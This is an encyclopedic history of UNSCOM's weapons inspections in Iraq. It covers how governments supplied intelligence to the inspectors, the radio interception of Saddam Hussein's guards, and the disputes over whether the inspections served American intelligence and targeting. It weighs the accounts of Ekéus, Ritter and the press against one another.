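# UNSCOM weapons inspections in Iraq and the use of inspection access for intelligence and military targeting

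## Why UNSCOM depended on the intelligence services of member states

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for banned weapons and oversaw their destruction after the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Its inspectors worked in Iraq until December 1998, and the Security Council replaced the commission a year later. Governments supplied it with experts, aircraft and secret information, and the United States supplied far more than any other. American agencies also used the inspectors' access to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces and the Iraqi army, and American planners used knowledge gained in inspections to help choose targets for the air strikes of December 1998. Nobody had planned for UNSCOM to work so closely with intelligence services, because the 1991 ceasefire terms relied on Iraq to tell the truth.

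### Weapons in exchange for oil exports

The Security Council set those terms in *Resolution 687* (1991), adopted on 3 April with Cuba voting against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and anything it had acquired towards a nuclear weapon. It would first declare the location, amount and type of every banned item within fifteen days. Inspectors would then verify the declaration at the declared sites and any others they chose. Finally, they would destroy the items, remove them or make them harmless, except for the missiles, which Iraq would destroy while inspectors watched. Once the Council approved a plan, it wanted Iraq to hand over its weapons within 45 days, with long-term monitoring afterwards to keep it from rearming.

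Iraq had a strong reason to comply, because disarming would end the embargo on its exports. Since August 1990 the Council had barred other countries from buying Iraqi goods, which in practice meant oil. Under paragraph 22 of the resolution, this ban would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had finished disarming. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who became UNSCOM's executive chairman, took these terms at face value. He had chaired the international negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty in 1984 and 1987, and his country had not fought in the war. In *Rolf Ekeus* (Krasno 1998), an interview for Yale University's oral history of the UN, he said he had expected six months of technical work. In Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000), he estimated that the embargo cost Iraq $30 million a day, and recalled hurrying into the job because he did not want even two days' delay on his conscience.

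The executive chairman decided where inspectors went. UNSCOM's twenty other members, whom governments had put forward, met only about twice a year. Ekéus was chairman until 1 July 1997. Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat and Ekéus's preferred successor, then held the post for two years. After him, Charles Duelfer, the American deputy chairman, ran what remained of the commission until December 1999.

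The Council gave the nuclear work to Hans Blix, Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. Ekéus told Krasno that the Council chose Blix rather than the agency itself because it wanted the agency's technical skill without letting the agency's governing board negotiate over Iraq. Blix's inspectors handled the nuclear sites that Iraq declared, but only UNSCOM's chairman could designate undeclared sites, including nuclear ones. Ekéus saw this as a way to spare the IAEA the political fights. In effect, the arrangement made UNSCOM responsible, in all four weapons categories, for deciding where Iraq might be hiding something.

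The Council had left the inspectors' powers vague, and UN officials filled the gap with a draft agreement. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker 1996) reports that Iraq first rejected the draft as an attack on its sovereignty, and accepted it on 14 May 1991 only after heavy pressure that included an implied threat of force. Jonathan Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, called the result the most intrusive international inspection regime to date. Under the main rights listed in the UN's own account of the commission, inspectors could travel without notice, enter any site above or below ground, copy any relevant record, interview people, photograph from the air, install monitoring equipment and communicate freely by radio and satellite. Ekéus later counted the receivers UNSCOM used to intercept Iraqi radio among the sensors that the rules allowed. These were terms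 for a defeated country, and UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, doubted in *Observations and Lessons Learned* that any later inspection regime would copy them.

### From checking declarations to searching

Iraq accepted the resolution on 6 April 1991 and submitted its first declaration twelve days later. According to the United Nations' *UNSCOM* chronology, Iraq declared some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles but denied having a biological weapons programme. Ekéus first had doubts at al-Muthanna, the main chemical weapons plant, where he and the first chemical team found freshly burned documents outside the laboratories. The plant was not secret, so he could not see why anyone would burn its papers.

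An incident in late June settled the matter. David Kay, an IAEA chief inspector, led a joint team to a military compound where UNSCOM suspected that Iraq was keeping parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Guards refused to let them in. While Kay argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a line of trucks leaving by the back. The team chased the trucks by car and photographed their loads until Iraqi soldiers opened fire. The UN chronology describes warning shots in the air, but Ekéus remembered soldiers shooting at the inspectors. He was following events from New York over a satellite link and ordered the team to withdraw. Iraq's ambassador told the Security Council that the trucks carried agricultural equipment. Some weeks later, inspectors found that the cargo included calutrons, which use large electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes and can enrich uranium for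 a bomb.

Satellite observations had guided the inspectors to the compound where they found the convoy, Ekéus said in an interview for the Yale-UN Oral History. American analysts had also seen large saucer-shaped objects in their images but could not identify them, and Tucker credits a human source with helping to explain what they were. UNSCOM therefore made its most important discovery, in its second month of work, by combining one government's satellite images with an informant's knowledge and the inspectors' own observations. Ekéus called the next breakthrough a coup by the inspectors, "but a coup based upon a tip-off". In September 1991 a team searched a building in central Baghdad on information from defectors and found drawings of a nuclear weapon design.

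How much had Iraq left out? Ekéus gave his own estimates in a second session with Krasno (1998), in *Rolf Ekeus*:

| Category | Share that Iraq declared, by Ekéus's estimate |
|---|---|
| Missiles | Half of its Scud missiles; a quarter of its real capability, counting secret production |
| Chemical weapons | "Some sixty percent" by quantity; later in the same interview, 75 percent |
| Biological weapons | Nothing |
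| Nuclear weapons programme | Nothing |

He was speaking from memory, and the two chemical figures show how rough the numbers are. They also do not cover everything Iraq concealed in that field, since it left out its entire programme for VX, the most poisonous nerve agent. The two zeros are more reliable, because Iraq had flatly denied having either programme and UNSCOM and the IAEA later uncovered both.

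Inspectors can check an honest declaration by counting, measuring and taking samples, but if they suspect that it is false, they also need to know where else to look. In a country of more than 400,000 square kilometres, the right to enter any building is of little use without that knowledge. Before the war, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites a couple of times a year and assessed the country favourably, while the weapons programme continued elsewhere. Ekéus concluded that UNSCOM should treat Iraq as guilty until it proved its innocence. He said that the IAEA started from the opposite presumption, which caused friction between the two organisations.

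Iraq soon made the search harder by moving documents and equipment around on trucks. Ekéus described convoys that changed course when Iraqi escorts radioed ahead which road the inspectors had taken. To catch a truck, inspectors needed information only hours old, which the UN had never collected.

### How the intelligence reached the inspectors

Ekéus began by writing to governments to ask what they knew about Iraq's weapons. He remembered that only the United States answered the first round of letters. Scott Ritter, an American who joined UNSCOM's staff in September 1991, said in another interview in the Yale series (Sutterlin, 1998, *Scott Ritter*) that about 35 countries replied. The two may be describing different rounds, or Ekéus may have counted only the useful replies. Ritter said Israel's was three pages of very basic figures. Ekéus did not think much of the early material. Governments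 sent finished summaries rather than raw data, and often slanted them to steer UNSCOM in ways that suited their own politics.

UNSCOM needed its own analysts to judge such material. A US Army colonel who was then its operations officer recruited Ritter to set up an Information Assessment Unit at UN headquarters in New York. Ritter had been a US Marine Corps intelligence officer, had inspected Soviet missile sites under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and had worked on operations against Iraq's Scud missiles during the Gulf War. At first the unit only received aerial photographs, kept them safe, and analyzed them enough for colleagues to plan an inspection. Its analysts soon began searching for suspect sites too. If they knew that a building had housed uranium enrichment, they looked for the same outline elsewhere, because Iraq sometimes had foreign contractors build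 one plant and then copied it in secret. They also circled double fences and watchtowers. Tucker reported that by 1996 the unit was choosing most of the sites for surprise inspections.

Much of its material came from the U-2, an American high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft that began flying over Iraq for UNSCOM in August or September 1991. In an interview with Sutterlin, Ritter described how a flight worked. The Information Assessment Unit sent a list of places to photograph to the US State Department, which passed it to the Defense Department. An Air Force crew flew the mission from Taif in Saudi Arabia. The film went to Washington, where American photo-interpreters read it and sent prints and a written report to New York. The United States paid for everything. Ekéus stressed that the pilot was formally under UNSCOM's command, which he thought might save the pilot from being hanged as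 a spy if Iraq shot the aircraft down. UNSCOM gave Iraq two days' notice of each flight, including the entry point and a time window but not the targets.

UNSCOM chose what to photograph, but the US government learned every choice in advance and saw every picture first. UNSCOM later reduced this control somewhat by bringing in photo-interpreters from other countries and obtaining the rolls of film as well as the prints. The US controlled satellite images more tightly. American officials showed them to UNSCOM's planners at briefings and then took them back, and at first they showed them only to Americans. Ritter said that UNSCOM's staff ended the Americans-only rule by threatening to do without the briefings.

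Those briefings often took place in Bahrain, where inspection teams gathered and trained before flying to Baghdad. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran a centre there called Gateway, after the American posts in Frankfurt and Japan that had prepared inspectors for the INF Treaty. The four governments owned Gateway, and the United States kept control of it. Its staff briefed teams on the sites they would visit and could show them satellite images only hours old. Gateway was hardly a secret from Iraq, whose embassy stood across a lagoon, though Sutterlin remarked that another of his interviewees had been reluctant to discuss it.

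By 1995 UNSCOM's staff had grown dissatisfied with the American analysis of the U-2 film. American interpreters studied fixed facilities one at a time, while UNSCOM was looking for trucks. Israel's military intelligence had long experience in finding moving targets and had been trying to help for years. It had sent information to Washington for UNSCOM's use, but American rules forbade passing on another country's intelligence unless American sources could confirm it, so the reports piled up. Ekéus had at first refused any direct contact with the Israelis as too sensitive. When Ritter proposed a mission to Tel Aviv in 1994, Ekéus replied, by Ritter's account, "If this gets out, we're dead." Iraq would have had a powerful argument against inspections if Arab governments had learned that a UN body was working with Israeli intelligence.

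He approved it anyway. Ritter went that October with a Russian colleague, Nikita Smidovich, and a German, Norbert Reineke. The Israelis wanted a pretext for cooperation that their politicians could accept, and Ritter suggested the U-2 photographs. UNSCOM would bring the film to Israel, Israeli interpreters would study it with UNSCOM's people, and their questions would open the way to other intelligence. The United States agreed to let the film go to Israel, and the work began in earnest in July 1995. Ritter judged American help the most extensive that UNSCOM received and Israeli help perhaps the most valuable. He was not a neutral judge, since he had pressed for the Israeli connection and then ran it, but he also said that by 1997 UNSCOM had used up most of what the Americans had to offer.

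### Who staffed the teams

Governments supplied most of the inspectors too. By the end of 1999, more than a thousand people from over forty countries had served on UNSCOM teams, by the UN's count. Most were experts whom a government lent for a couple of weeks and continued to pay. UNSCOM could hardly have afforded to pay them itself. It had no share of the regular UN budget, and in the early years it relied on frozen Iraqi assets and donations. Ekéus remembered signing six-month contracts with two months' money in hand. Even after Iraqi oil sales began to cover its costs in December 1996, UNSCOM spent only $25 million to $30 million a year. The UN valued the aircraft, equipment and personnel that governments provided at about twice UNSCOM's cash spending. By that estimate, about two-thirds of the commission's resources came in kind, and the governments providing them could withdraw them.

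Ekéus told Krasno that he put expertise far ahead of nationality because few countries had the people he needed. Only the five recognised nuclear powers had nuclear weapons designers. Ekéus jokingly asked other states that he believed had the bomb for some of theirs, and they replied that they had none. Six or seven countries provided almost all the biologists. Missile specialists came from a handful of major powers, including Germany, because the East German army had used Scuds. China declined to lend any. Ekéus thought this was because experts who work together every day start discussing how they did things at home.

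This is a good argument for taking a British or American weapons designer over a less qualified person from elsewhere. It explains less well why Britons and Americans held so many of the posts that required no knowledge of bomb design, such as those for planners, linguists, radio operators, medics and people to watch the gates. Ritter said that "the important positions gravitated" to the two countries because they had good people and were willing to send them, while lesser jobs went to other nationalities for the sake of balance. He said early attempts to choose leaders by country had gone badly, and Americans and Britons had stepped in to do the work. Important exceptions included Smidovich, a Russian who helped run the missile inspections, and a Swedish admiral who ran the Baghdad centre. But the United States and Britain were also the governments most hostile to Saddam Hussein, and Iraq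 could see who was leading the searches.

UNSCOM came to depend on the US government even for Ritter's salary. The UN paid him from September 1991 to February 1994. He returned to UNSCOM for four months that autumn as a serving Marine, then resigned from the Marine Corps, and from July 1995 the US Defense Department paid him. By his account, UNSCOM had wanted to put him on the UN payroll, but new UN staffing rules prevented it, so it had to ask Washington every six months to extend his contract. By then he was in charge of the Israeli cooperation and of the inspections aimed at Iraq's concealment. The US government could therefore have removed the man who ran the commission's most sensitive work by letting his contract lapse. This does not show that he took orders from the Pentagon, and he described himself as a fierce defender of UNSCOM's independence. The rules for UNSCOM's successor were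 meant to end such employment arrangements.

### What went back to the capitals

Governments would keep sharing secrets with UNSCOM only if it protected them, so Ekéus was careful about what he disclosed. When inspectors identified a foreign company that had sold equipment to Iraq, he told only that company's government, even though members of the US Congress wanted him to publish the names. He reasoned that a government whose firms were exposed would never help again. He guarded inspection plans just as closely. The chairman, the mission planner, the team leader and the analysts who had proposed the target knew it in advance, but the other inspectors learned it when they arrived.

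Every inspector also promised in writing to report only to the chairman and take no instructions from any government. A government that wanted information had to ask Ekéus, who might release an inspection report with the sensitive parts removed. He admitted that an intelligence agency might place someone on a team, but thought such people were easy to spot, since a real chemical weapons specialist has spent a career in laboratories. In 2000 he still believed that most inspectors had kept their word.

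Ritter thought this naive. He told Sutterlin that a missile expert who works for the American government cannot refuse to tell it what he has seen. Ekéus had authorised such contacts when governments were open about them, so that nobody had to break a rule. Ritter said that governments held private debriefings anyway, and that every inspector supplied by a government took part. He accused Russian officials of questioning their inspectors even in Baghdad and passing the answers to Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister. He could not have known what every inspector did, and he made the charge against Russia just after resigning in anger at the Security Council. But he did not exempt his own country, and he explained why the practice had troubled so few people at UNSCOM: "you didn't mind it when the government's on your side."

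The countries behind Gateway could get information from the inspections openly. When a team returned to Bahrain, Gateway's staff arranged its debriefing and sent the information to the governments concerned. Analysts in the capitals compared it with their other sources and sent their conclusions to the Information Assessment Unit, which used them to plan the next inspection. UNSCOM gained a great deal from this exchange. But a government could also learn from the same debriefings how a guarded compound was laid out and who protected it. UNSCOM had no way to check how else governments used the information once it had left Bahrain.

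## The radio interception that UNSCOM approved, 1996–1998

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. According to TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999), he told the CIA that the Special Security Organization (SSO) and the Special Republican Guard (SRG) ran the system for hiding banned weapons from UNSCOM. Both organisations also guarded Saddam Hussein and his palaces. UNSCOM soon began intercepting their radio traffic, and its recordings contained information about both hidden weapons and the president's security.

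UNSCOM had the idea before Kamel defected. Ritter told Sutterlin that Israeli papers from 1994 had first let him attach names and organisations to a vague suspicion, while his colleagues were searching the same papers for chemical formulas. He thought Kamel's technical information was limited, and he blamed the CIA for alienating Kamel by sending too many people to question him. The defection mattered more for Iraq's response, which was to admit that it had been hiding material, lead Ekéus to a chicken farm and hand over 1.5 million pages of documents. Until then, Ekéus had let Ritter plan more aggressive searches but had not authorised them. Ritter suspected that Ekéus did not know how to explain them to the Security Council. In FRONTLINE's *What UNSCOM Achieved*, an interview for an American television documentary, Ritter said that Ekéus told him to go ahead after the defection.

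### Bodyguards who also hid weapons

UNSCOM called the units and procedures that hid Iraq's weapons the "concealment mechanism". By 1998 Ritter believed he knew how it worked. Saddam Hussein's secretary, Abid Hamid Mahmoud, oversaw cells of three trusted men. Each cell hid one programme and did not know about the other cells. When a cell had to move something, it called on the SRG for trucks and soldiers, who did not know what they were carrying. An intelligence section tried to work out where the inspectors would go next. Mahmoud was also in charge of the president's personal protection. Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, a *Boston Globe* article, quoted Ritter as saying that Mahmoud was one of only three people who knew where Saddam Hussein spent the night.

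The *Washington Post* article *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) cites American and UN officials who said the guards used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. A scanner tuned to one of these frequencies might record an order to drive a truck out of the inspectors' way and, a minute later, a message about the president's motorcade. Nobody could tell the two apart without decoding and translating the recording, so whoever did this learned the contents of both. Even messages only about concealment showed which units the regime trusted most and who gave them orders.

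Ekéus considered the listening lawful and said he had ordered it himself. In his 2000 interview for the Yale-UN Oral History, he said the Iraqis were taking down every word the inspectors spoke, so he decided to listen in return. He made it a multinational effort and put a country other than the United States in the lead.

Ekéus also told Lippman and Gellman that he had briefed members of the Security Council in early 1997, warning them that tracking weapons could produce information useful for tracking Saddam Hussein. This is the best evidence that UNSCOM's leadership did not hide the problem, but it is Ekéus's own recollection, given when newspapers were accusing UNSCOM of spying. The briefing also came about a year after the listening began. It was probably general, since UNSCOM no longer trusted the Council with operational details. Ritter told Sutterlin that the staff expected France,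 Russia and China to pass such details to Iraq.

### From scanner to transcript

Ritter proposed the operation to the Israelis on a visit in 1995. He asked for commercial scanners that covered all frequencies, and for recorders that inspectors could carry. In 1996 Ekéus approved what UNSCOM called "special collection missions", which Lynch's sources said began in February. Lynch's sources also said that the United States supplied the scanners, while TIME and the *Washington Post* reported that they came from Israel. TIME reported that inspectors carried the equipment around the country in backpacks, and Lynch that they listened from their Baghdad headquarters, though they may well have done both.

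The United States already had satellites and aircraft listening to Iraq, but Barton Gellman explained in FRONTLINE's *what it took* that the guards used very high frequency (VHF) radios, whose short range made them very hard to hear from the air or from space. The Iraqis had also bought the best European encryption equipment, so they had good reason to think their conversations were secure. Someone had to be nearby with a receiver to record the conversations reliably. UNSCOM had the right to drive around Baghdad, so its access was valuable even to the United States.

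The inspectors first worked out which frequencies the security services used, then recorded traffic from the SSO, the SRG, a presidential office and the National Monitoring Directorate, the Iraqi body that dealt with UNSCOM. Couriers carried the digital tapes to Britain, Israel or the United States, where specialists broke the encryption and linguists translated the Arabic. The speakers used code words even on encrypted radios, such as "eagle" for a missile in Gellman's example, so someone familiar with Iraqi habits then had to work out what they meant.

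Some of the recordings included warnings to weapons sites that an inspection team was coming, and instructions to hide things. But UNSCOM never heard them in time to act. By the time a transcript came back, whatever the guards were moving was long gone. The recordings were useful for learning Iraq's methods. UNSCOM discovered, for example, that the men who looked like traffic police along its routes were reporting on its convoys over the intelligence services' network, so Iraq had some warning of even unannounced inspections while the convoy was still on its way.

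TIME reported that British analysts had to go through thousands of hours of Arabic conversation, 99 per cent of which was useless.

Ritter told Lynch that his team knew "a hell of a lot" about presidential security but would "dump" anything that concerned Saddam Hussein's personal safety. UNSCOM could throw away its own copy, but the foreign analysts who had decoded the tape had already read the material, and they worked for their own governments. Ritter was franker with Sutterlin, acknowledging that information about the SRG unrelated to weapons had reached the American, British and Israeli governments because he worked on his analysis with their experts. He said it would be "extremely naive" to think that those governments had no use for it. To keep the information from other governments, he left his full reports out of UNSCOM's files and reserved them for the chairman.

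### Inspections meant to provoke a response

The scanners were most useful when the guards had urgent messages to send, so UNSCOM designed inspections to alarm the guards. It called this method "Shake the Tree".

Ritter described the routine to Sutterlin. His team flew into Baghdad, which put the Iraqis on alert. That evening he told his Iraqi counterparts when to be ready and how many vehicles he would bring, but not where he was going. The convoy set off in the morning, and the team leaders opened sealed envelopes on the road to learn their destination. Meanwhile, the U-2 flew overhead, American satellites and signals aircraft watched and listened from outside Iraq, and the scanners recorded the guards' conversations. Inspectors spread around the area wrote down number plates, who was in each vehicle, and the moment anyone picked up a radio. If one officer picked up a handset just as another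 answered elsewhere, the analysts could link the two men before decoding anything they said.

Ritter sometimes chose a site where he knew there was nothing to find. He could then compare the guards' behaviour there with their behaviour at a site he suspected. He told Sutterlin that this was "a new level of inspection", unlike traditional arms control.

It also made the results hard for outsiders to judge. Iraq complained that Ritter had taken part in 28 inspections of 475 sites without finding any hidden weapons or components. He replied that guards had kept his teams out at gunpoint or delayed them for hours while they emptied the building. On other occasions, he said, UNSCOM had caught the Iraqis in the act and kept quiet to protect its intelligence operation. This may be true, but the Security Council had no way to check it.

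Iraqi guards held up the first of these inspections for hours in March 1996. In June they kept a team out of a site that seemed to contain Scud missiles, and Ekéus called off the search and went to Baghdad to negotiate better access. Mylroie (1998), in *UNSCOM, the US, and Iraq's Proscribed Weapons*, blamed the White House for not backing Ekéus with a threat of force. Her newsletter campaigned for a tougher policy on Iraq, so there is more reason to doubt her judgement of the administration than her dates.

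An incident in September 1997 shows that captured documents could be as ambiguous as the radio traffic. Diane Seaman, an American biologist leading a separate inspection, entered a food laboratory by the back stairs and took briefcases from two SSO men who were hurrying out. The papers inside had the SSO's letterhead and mentioned "biological activity" and *Clostridium perfringens*. This bacterium causes gas gangrene, and Iraq had once turned it into a weapon, but it is also a common cause of food poisoning, so the papers could have concerned a hidden weapon or the safety of the president's meals. Ritter thought they justified a night inspection of SSO offices in the presidential palace quarter, but guards with loaded weapons stopped his fourteen-vehicle convoy on the way.

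### The American takeover of March 1998

By the end of 1997, TIME reported, Butler and his colleagues feared that the Iraqis would search an inspector and find the equipment. The British were also tired of the tapes. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, offered a system that nobody had to carry. In March 1998, operatives of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency entered Baghdad as members of an UNSCOM team and installed it.

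The new devices tracked only the frequencies that interested the NSA. They relayed the intercepted conversations to a satellite uplink in a nearby country, which sent them to NSA headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. Mike Frost, a former Canadian eavesdropping specialist, described to FRONTLINE how such a station could fit inside an office safe, where its journalists believed the Baghdad equipment had been kept. He was reasoning from a station he had helped to run in Moscow, so his account shows only how the Baghdad system could have worked. An amplifier would strengthen the signals from a hidden antenna, and other circuits would separate overlapping conversations. A filter would then pass only those containing chosen words, such as "anthrax" or "Saddam Hussein". The equipment would compress the recordings so that a small transmitter could send them in bursts too short for the Iraqis to detect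 easily. The safe's steel walls would keep stray emissions from reaching anyone listening in the street.

The journalists cited here agreed that an American agency was in charge of the new equipment but disagreed about almost everything else. Vest and Madsen (1999) compared their reports in *A Most Unusual Collection Agency*. The *New York Times* described one CIA spy setting up one automated device, the *Wall Street Journal* described one NSA device, and TIME described several military operatives planting bugs. TIME also reported that the devices left Iraq in the UN's baggage in December 1998, but Lippman and Gellman saw signs that the monitoring continued afterwards.

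The change went well beyond replacing a backpack with a box, as the details in the *Washington Post* show:

| Step | 1996–1997 | From March 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing frequencies | Inspectors mapped them | The NSA chose them |
| Recording | Inspectors made tapes | Automated devices relayed the signals |
| Decoding and translation | Britain, Israel and the United States | The NSA |
| What UNSCOM received | Complete transcripts from Israel | Partial transcripts |
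| Who at UNSCOM could see it | Ritter and others working on concealment | Butler and Duelfer |

The partial transcripts were of a kind known as "tear line", in which an intelligence agency writes the part of a report that it can share below a line and withholds the part above it. Butler and Duelfer could judge whether an extract was useful, but could not see what the NSA had left out. When UNSCOM had its own tapes, it could in principle have given the same recording to two governments and compared their transcripts, but it no longer had any tapes.

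American officials said that they passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work, but they were the wrong people to decide what was relevant. An SRG unit that left its barracks at midnight might have been moving documents or changing the president's guard. Ritter's team had spent two years learning to tell the difference, but the new rules prevented it from seeing the transcripts.

Some UNSCOM officials came to believe that the NSA was deliberately slow to return material, to avoid revealing how well the system worked. Their suspicions grew strong enough that the Americans arranged for them to visit Fort Meade and inspect the raw intercepts, a real concession from a very secretive agency. But the visitors could examine only what the NSA showed them, and one visit could not establish whether the agency would withhold material later.

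### Why the Americans took over

Ritter told Lynch that in March 1998 the United States pressed Britain and Israel to stop helping UNSCOM, and that in April it took control of the interception with Butler's approval. "They bullied their way in and took it over," he said. By the time Ritter resigned in August, the Americans had not given UNSCOM's inspectors a single briefing on what they had heard.

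Ritter told Vest and Madsen that Washington insisted everyone involved hold an American security clearance, but also wanted a foreigner to operate the equipment. He said Britain withdrew its people when the Americans would not explain how they would use the data. A British intelligence officer told Vest and Madsen that there was also bad feeling because the NSA had broken a UN code used by British and French peacekeepers in Bosnia. Ritter then had to ask Australia for a specialist, who reached Baghdad in July. By Ritter's account, the specialist told him within weeks that he was handling a very high volume of data and hearing nothing back about its value. The specialist thought it was a massive intelligence operation that did not fit UNSCOM's purpose. This account comes through Ritter, so it is weaker evidence than the specialist's own testimony would be.

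American officials told Lippman and Gellman that they had acted to protect the inspectors. They said they had cut off only Ritter, not UNSCOM. His marriage to a Russian had raised security questions, and the Justice Department was investigating whether he had improperly given classified information to Israel. Officials feared that Saddam Hussein would use the investigation as propaganda. Ritter told FRONTLINE that the US government had approved in writing every request to take U-2 film to Israel. He thought American agencies were using the inquiry to destroy a rival, because Israeli help had made UNSCOM less dependent on them.

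These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Ritter could testify only that nothing reached him and the inspectors around him, since he could not know what Butler and Duelfer were reading. His testimony also fits the American account, in which only those two men were allowed to see the transcripts. The safety argument is plausible too, since Iraq would probably have harshly treated any inspector it caught wearing a scanner. But safety explains only why a machine replaced the backpack. UNSCOM could have kept the machine's recordings and continued sending them to Israel. The NSA's wish to hide its abilities and control the results better explains why UNSCOM did not.

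Butler denied that there had been any takeover, telling Lynch it was "completely false" that he had handed such a function to the Americans to run inside UNSCOM. He also said at a press conference that UNSCOM had never spied for anybody, Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* in the *Washington Post*. A day later, American officials described the NSA system in the same newspaper and said Butler was one of the two people at UNSCOM with access to the intelligence it produced. Butler may have meant that he had kept formal authority, or that the purpose had always been to find weapons. He also had a strong reason to deny a takeover, because Russia and China wanted him out and an admission would have helped them.

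None of these articles quotes an order, an agreement or a transcript from the operation. Ekéus confirmed on the record that he had ordered the listening and had briefed Council members, and Ritter, also on the record, described the scanners and accused Washington of taking over. The accounts of the shared frequencies, the relay to Fort Meade, the partial transcripts, the restriction to two readers and the visit to the NSA all come from unnamed American and UN officials.

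Some of this anonymous testimony deserves more trust than the rest. In the autumn of 1998 American officials persuaded the *Washington Post* to withhold details of the operation, and until 7 January 1999 they denied using intelligence connected with UNSCOM for American purposes. When they then confirmed that the NSA had kept part of the material, they were admitting something they had tried to hide. Their assurance that they had shared everything relevant did not go against their interests, and UNSCOM could not check it. The UN officials had their own motives, since some of the secretary-general's staff reportedly wanted Butler removed.

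In his 2000 interview, Ekéus said any American misuse was more a matter for his successor's time in charge. He had heard reports that one individual had broken his trust and tried to organise an undercover operation inside UNSCOM. He did not know whether this was true, but if it was, it was "stupid beyond belief", because it gave Russia and others a reason to attack the commission. The distinction between their tenures was convenient for him. The Americans took control of the listening only after he had left, but foreign governments were already hearing about presidential security on the tapes he approved.

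### Ritter's resignation and his reliability

Much of this history depends on Ritter's account, so his reliability matters. He resigned publicly in August 1998, after Iraq had stopped the searches. He told Sutterlin that Washington no longer wanted inspections that would make it choose between backing down and using force. In June 1998 UNSCOM had secretly planned surprise raids on two sites, and Butler had sent senior staff to brief London and Washington, according to *Washington Post* reporting quoted in Mylroie's newsletter, Iraq News (1998). Ritter said that the United States stopped the raids. When he told American officials that he was leaving, he asked why they would not let him inspect, and they answered that they were "not prepared to go to war". Butler was telling his staff that they had to redefine their objectives. Ritter took this to mean that UNSCOM would clear Iraq while knowing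 that Iraq was still hiding weapons.

Other evidence supports him on American policy. Mylroie reported that a senior official had told the *Post* that the administration decided in the spring to slow UNSCOM's most controversial work, to take "the trigger out of Butler's hands for going to war". Washington had also asked Butler in January to withdraw Ritter from Baghdad and abandon a search of the SSO's headquarters. In March, under pressure from Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and the national security adviser, Sandy Berger, Butler removed Ritter from an inspection, but reinstated him after the other team leaders revolted.

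Ritter was much less reliable about what Iraq still had. The Washington Institute's *Uncovering Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a summary of a 1998 discussion, treats the existence of three Iraqi "implosion-type nuclear weapons" as established. Ritter had made the claim at a closed meeting at the institute, according to an Israeli newspaper report relayed by the news agency JTA. Searchers found no such weapons after the 2003 invasion.

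Ritter could also mislead to protect a secret. In October 1998, Sutterlin asked him about an interview in which he had spoken of "breaking a code" with Israeli help. Ritter said he had meant it metaphorically. He answered "No" when asked whether there had been any code-breaking, but added that he could not discuss sources and methods. Less than three months later, officials named Unit 8200, an Israeli military unit, among those that had decoded the tapes. Ritter also assured Vest and Madsen that no American spies could have worked under UNSCOM cover in Baghdad without his knowledge while he was there. But TIME's sources described such spies at work in March 1998, five months before he resigned.

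He is a good witness to how the first phase worked, because he ran it and American officials later confirmed its outline. He was shut out of the second phase, was angry about it, and had written a book telling his side. He could describe what had stopped reaching him, but he had to infer what the NSA was doing with it.

### The by-product defence

American officials said that the operation existed to help UNSCOM find weapons and that anything else was a bonus. They did not say that their government had ignored what it overheard about Saddam Hussein. A senior intelligence official asked TIME whether eavesdroppers were expected to cover their ears whenever they came across something useful by chance. The State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, denied that the United States had ever worked with UNSCOM "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Lippman and Goshko noted that this wording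 did not rule out an operation that was meant to find weapons but also served American ends.

This is a reasonable defence for 1996 and 1997. UNSCOM needed to know how the SSO and SRG moved weapons, its chairman had approved the listening, and nobody could record only the relevant traffic on a shared frequency. Ritter added that Iraq had created the problem by giving its bodyguards the job of hiding weapons.

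It works less well for the months after March 1998. The United States then chose the frequencies and decided what to pass on. Officials acknowledged that it kept material that might help to destabilise Saddam Hussein, whereas Ritter claimed that his team threw such information away. The NSA had obtained the material that the United States kept through inspection access, which the Security Council had granted for disarmament, even if one could argue that UNSCOM had no business with it and was better off without it.

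The officials told the *Washington Post* that the interception had been of little use in the campaign against the Iraqi government. One told *TIME* that it had helped "only moderately", because the United States was already directing enormous intelligence resources at Iraq. The officials were defending themselves, and outsiders could not check the claim. But they conceded that the devices had recorded information that could be used to track Saddam Hussein's security team and provide details on possible bombing targets.

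## Intelligence collection that UNSCOM's leaders said they did not know about

Ekéus had ordered the eavesdropping on Saddam Hussein's guards, and American officials said that Butler read what the NSA returned from it. On 2 March 1999 the *Washington Post* reporter Barton Gellman disclosed a separate operation that, by his account, UNSCOM had never approved. American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras to Baghdad, and used them to eavesdrop on the Iraqi army. His article, *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via UN* (later reprinted by the Institute for Public Accuracy), said the spying lasted three years and cited government employees and "documents describing the classified operation". The documents gave this story a firmer basis than the January stories, which had relied mostly on unnamed officials for such details.

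### What the cameras were for

UNSCOM had to find Iraq's hidden weapons and monitor its factories to make sure they did not produce more. Ekéus described the routine monitoring in *Shifting Priorities*, an interview for *Arms Control Today* (Scoblic and Rice, 2000). Inspectors returned to plants they knew in detail, checked the machines against a list, compared the raw materials coming in with the products going out, and asked about any missing or new engineers. Iraq seldom complained about these visits, unlike the searches of undeclared sites, which led to the confrontations.

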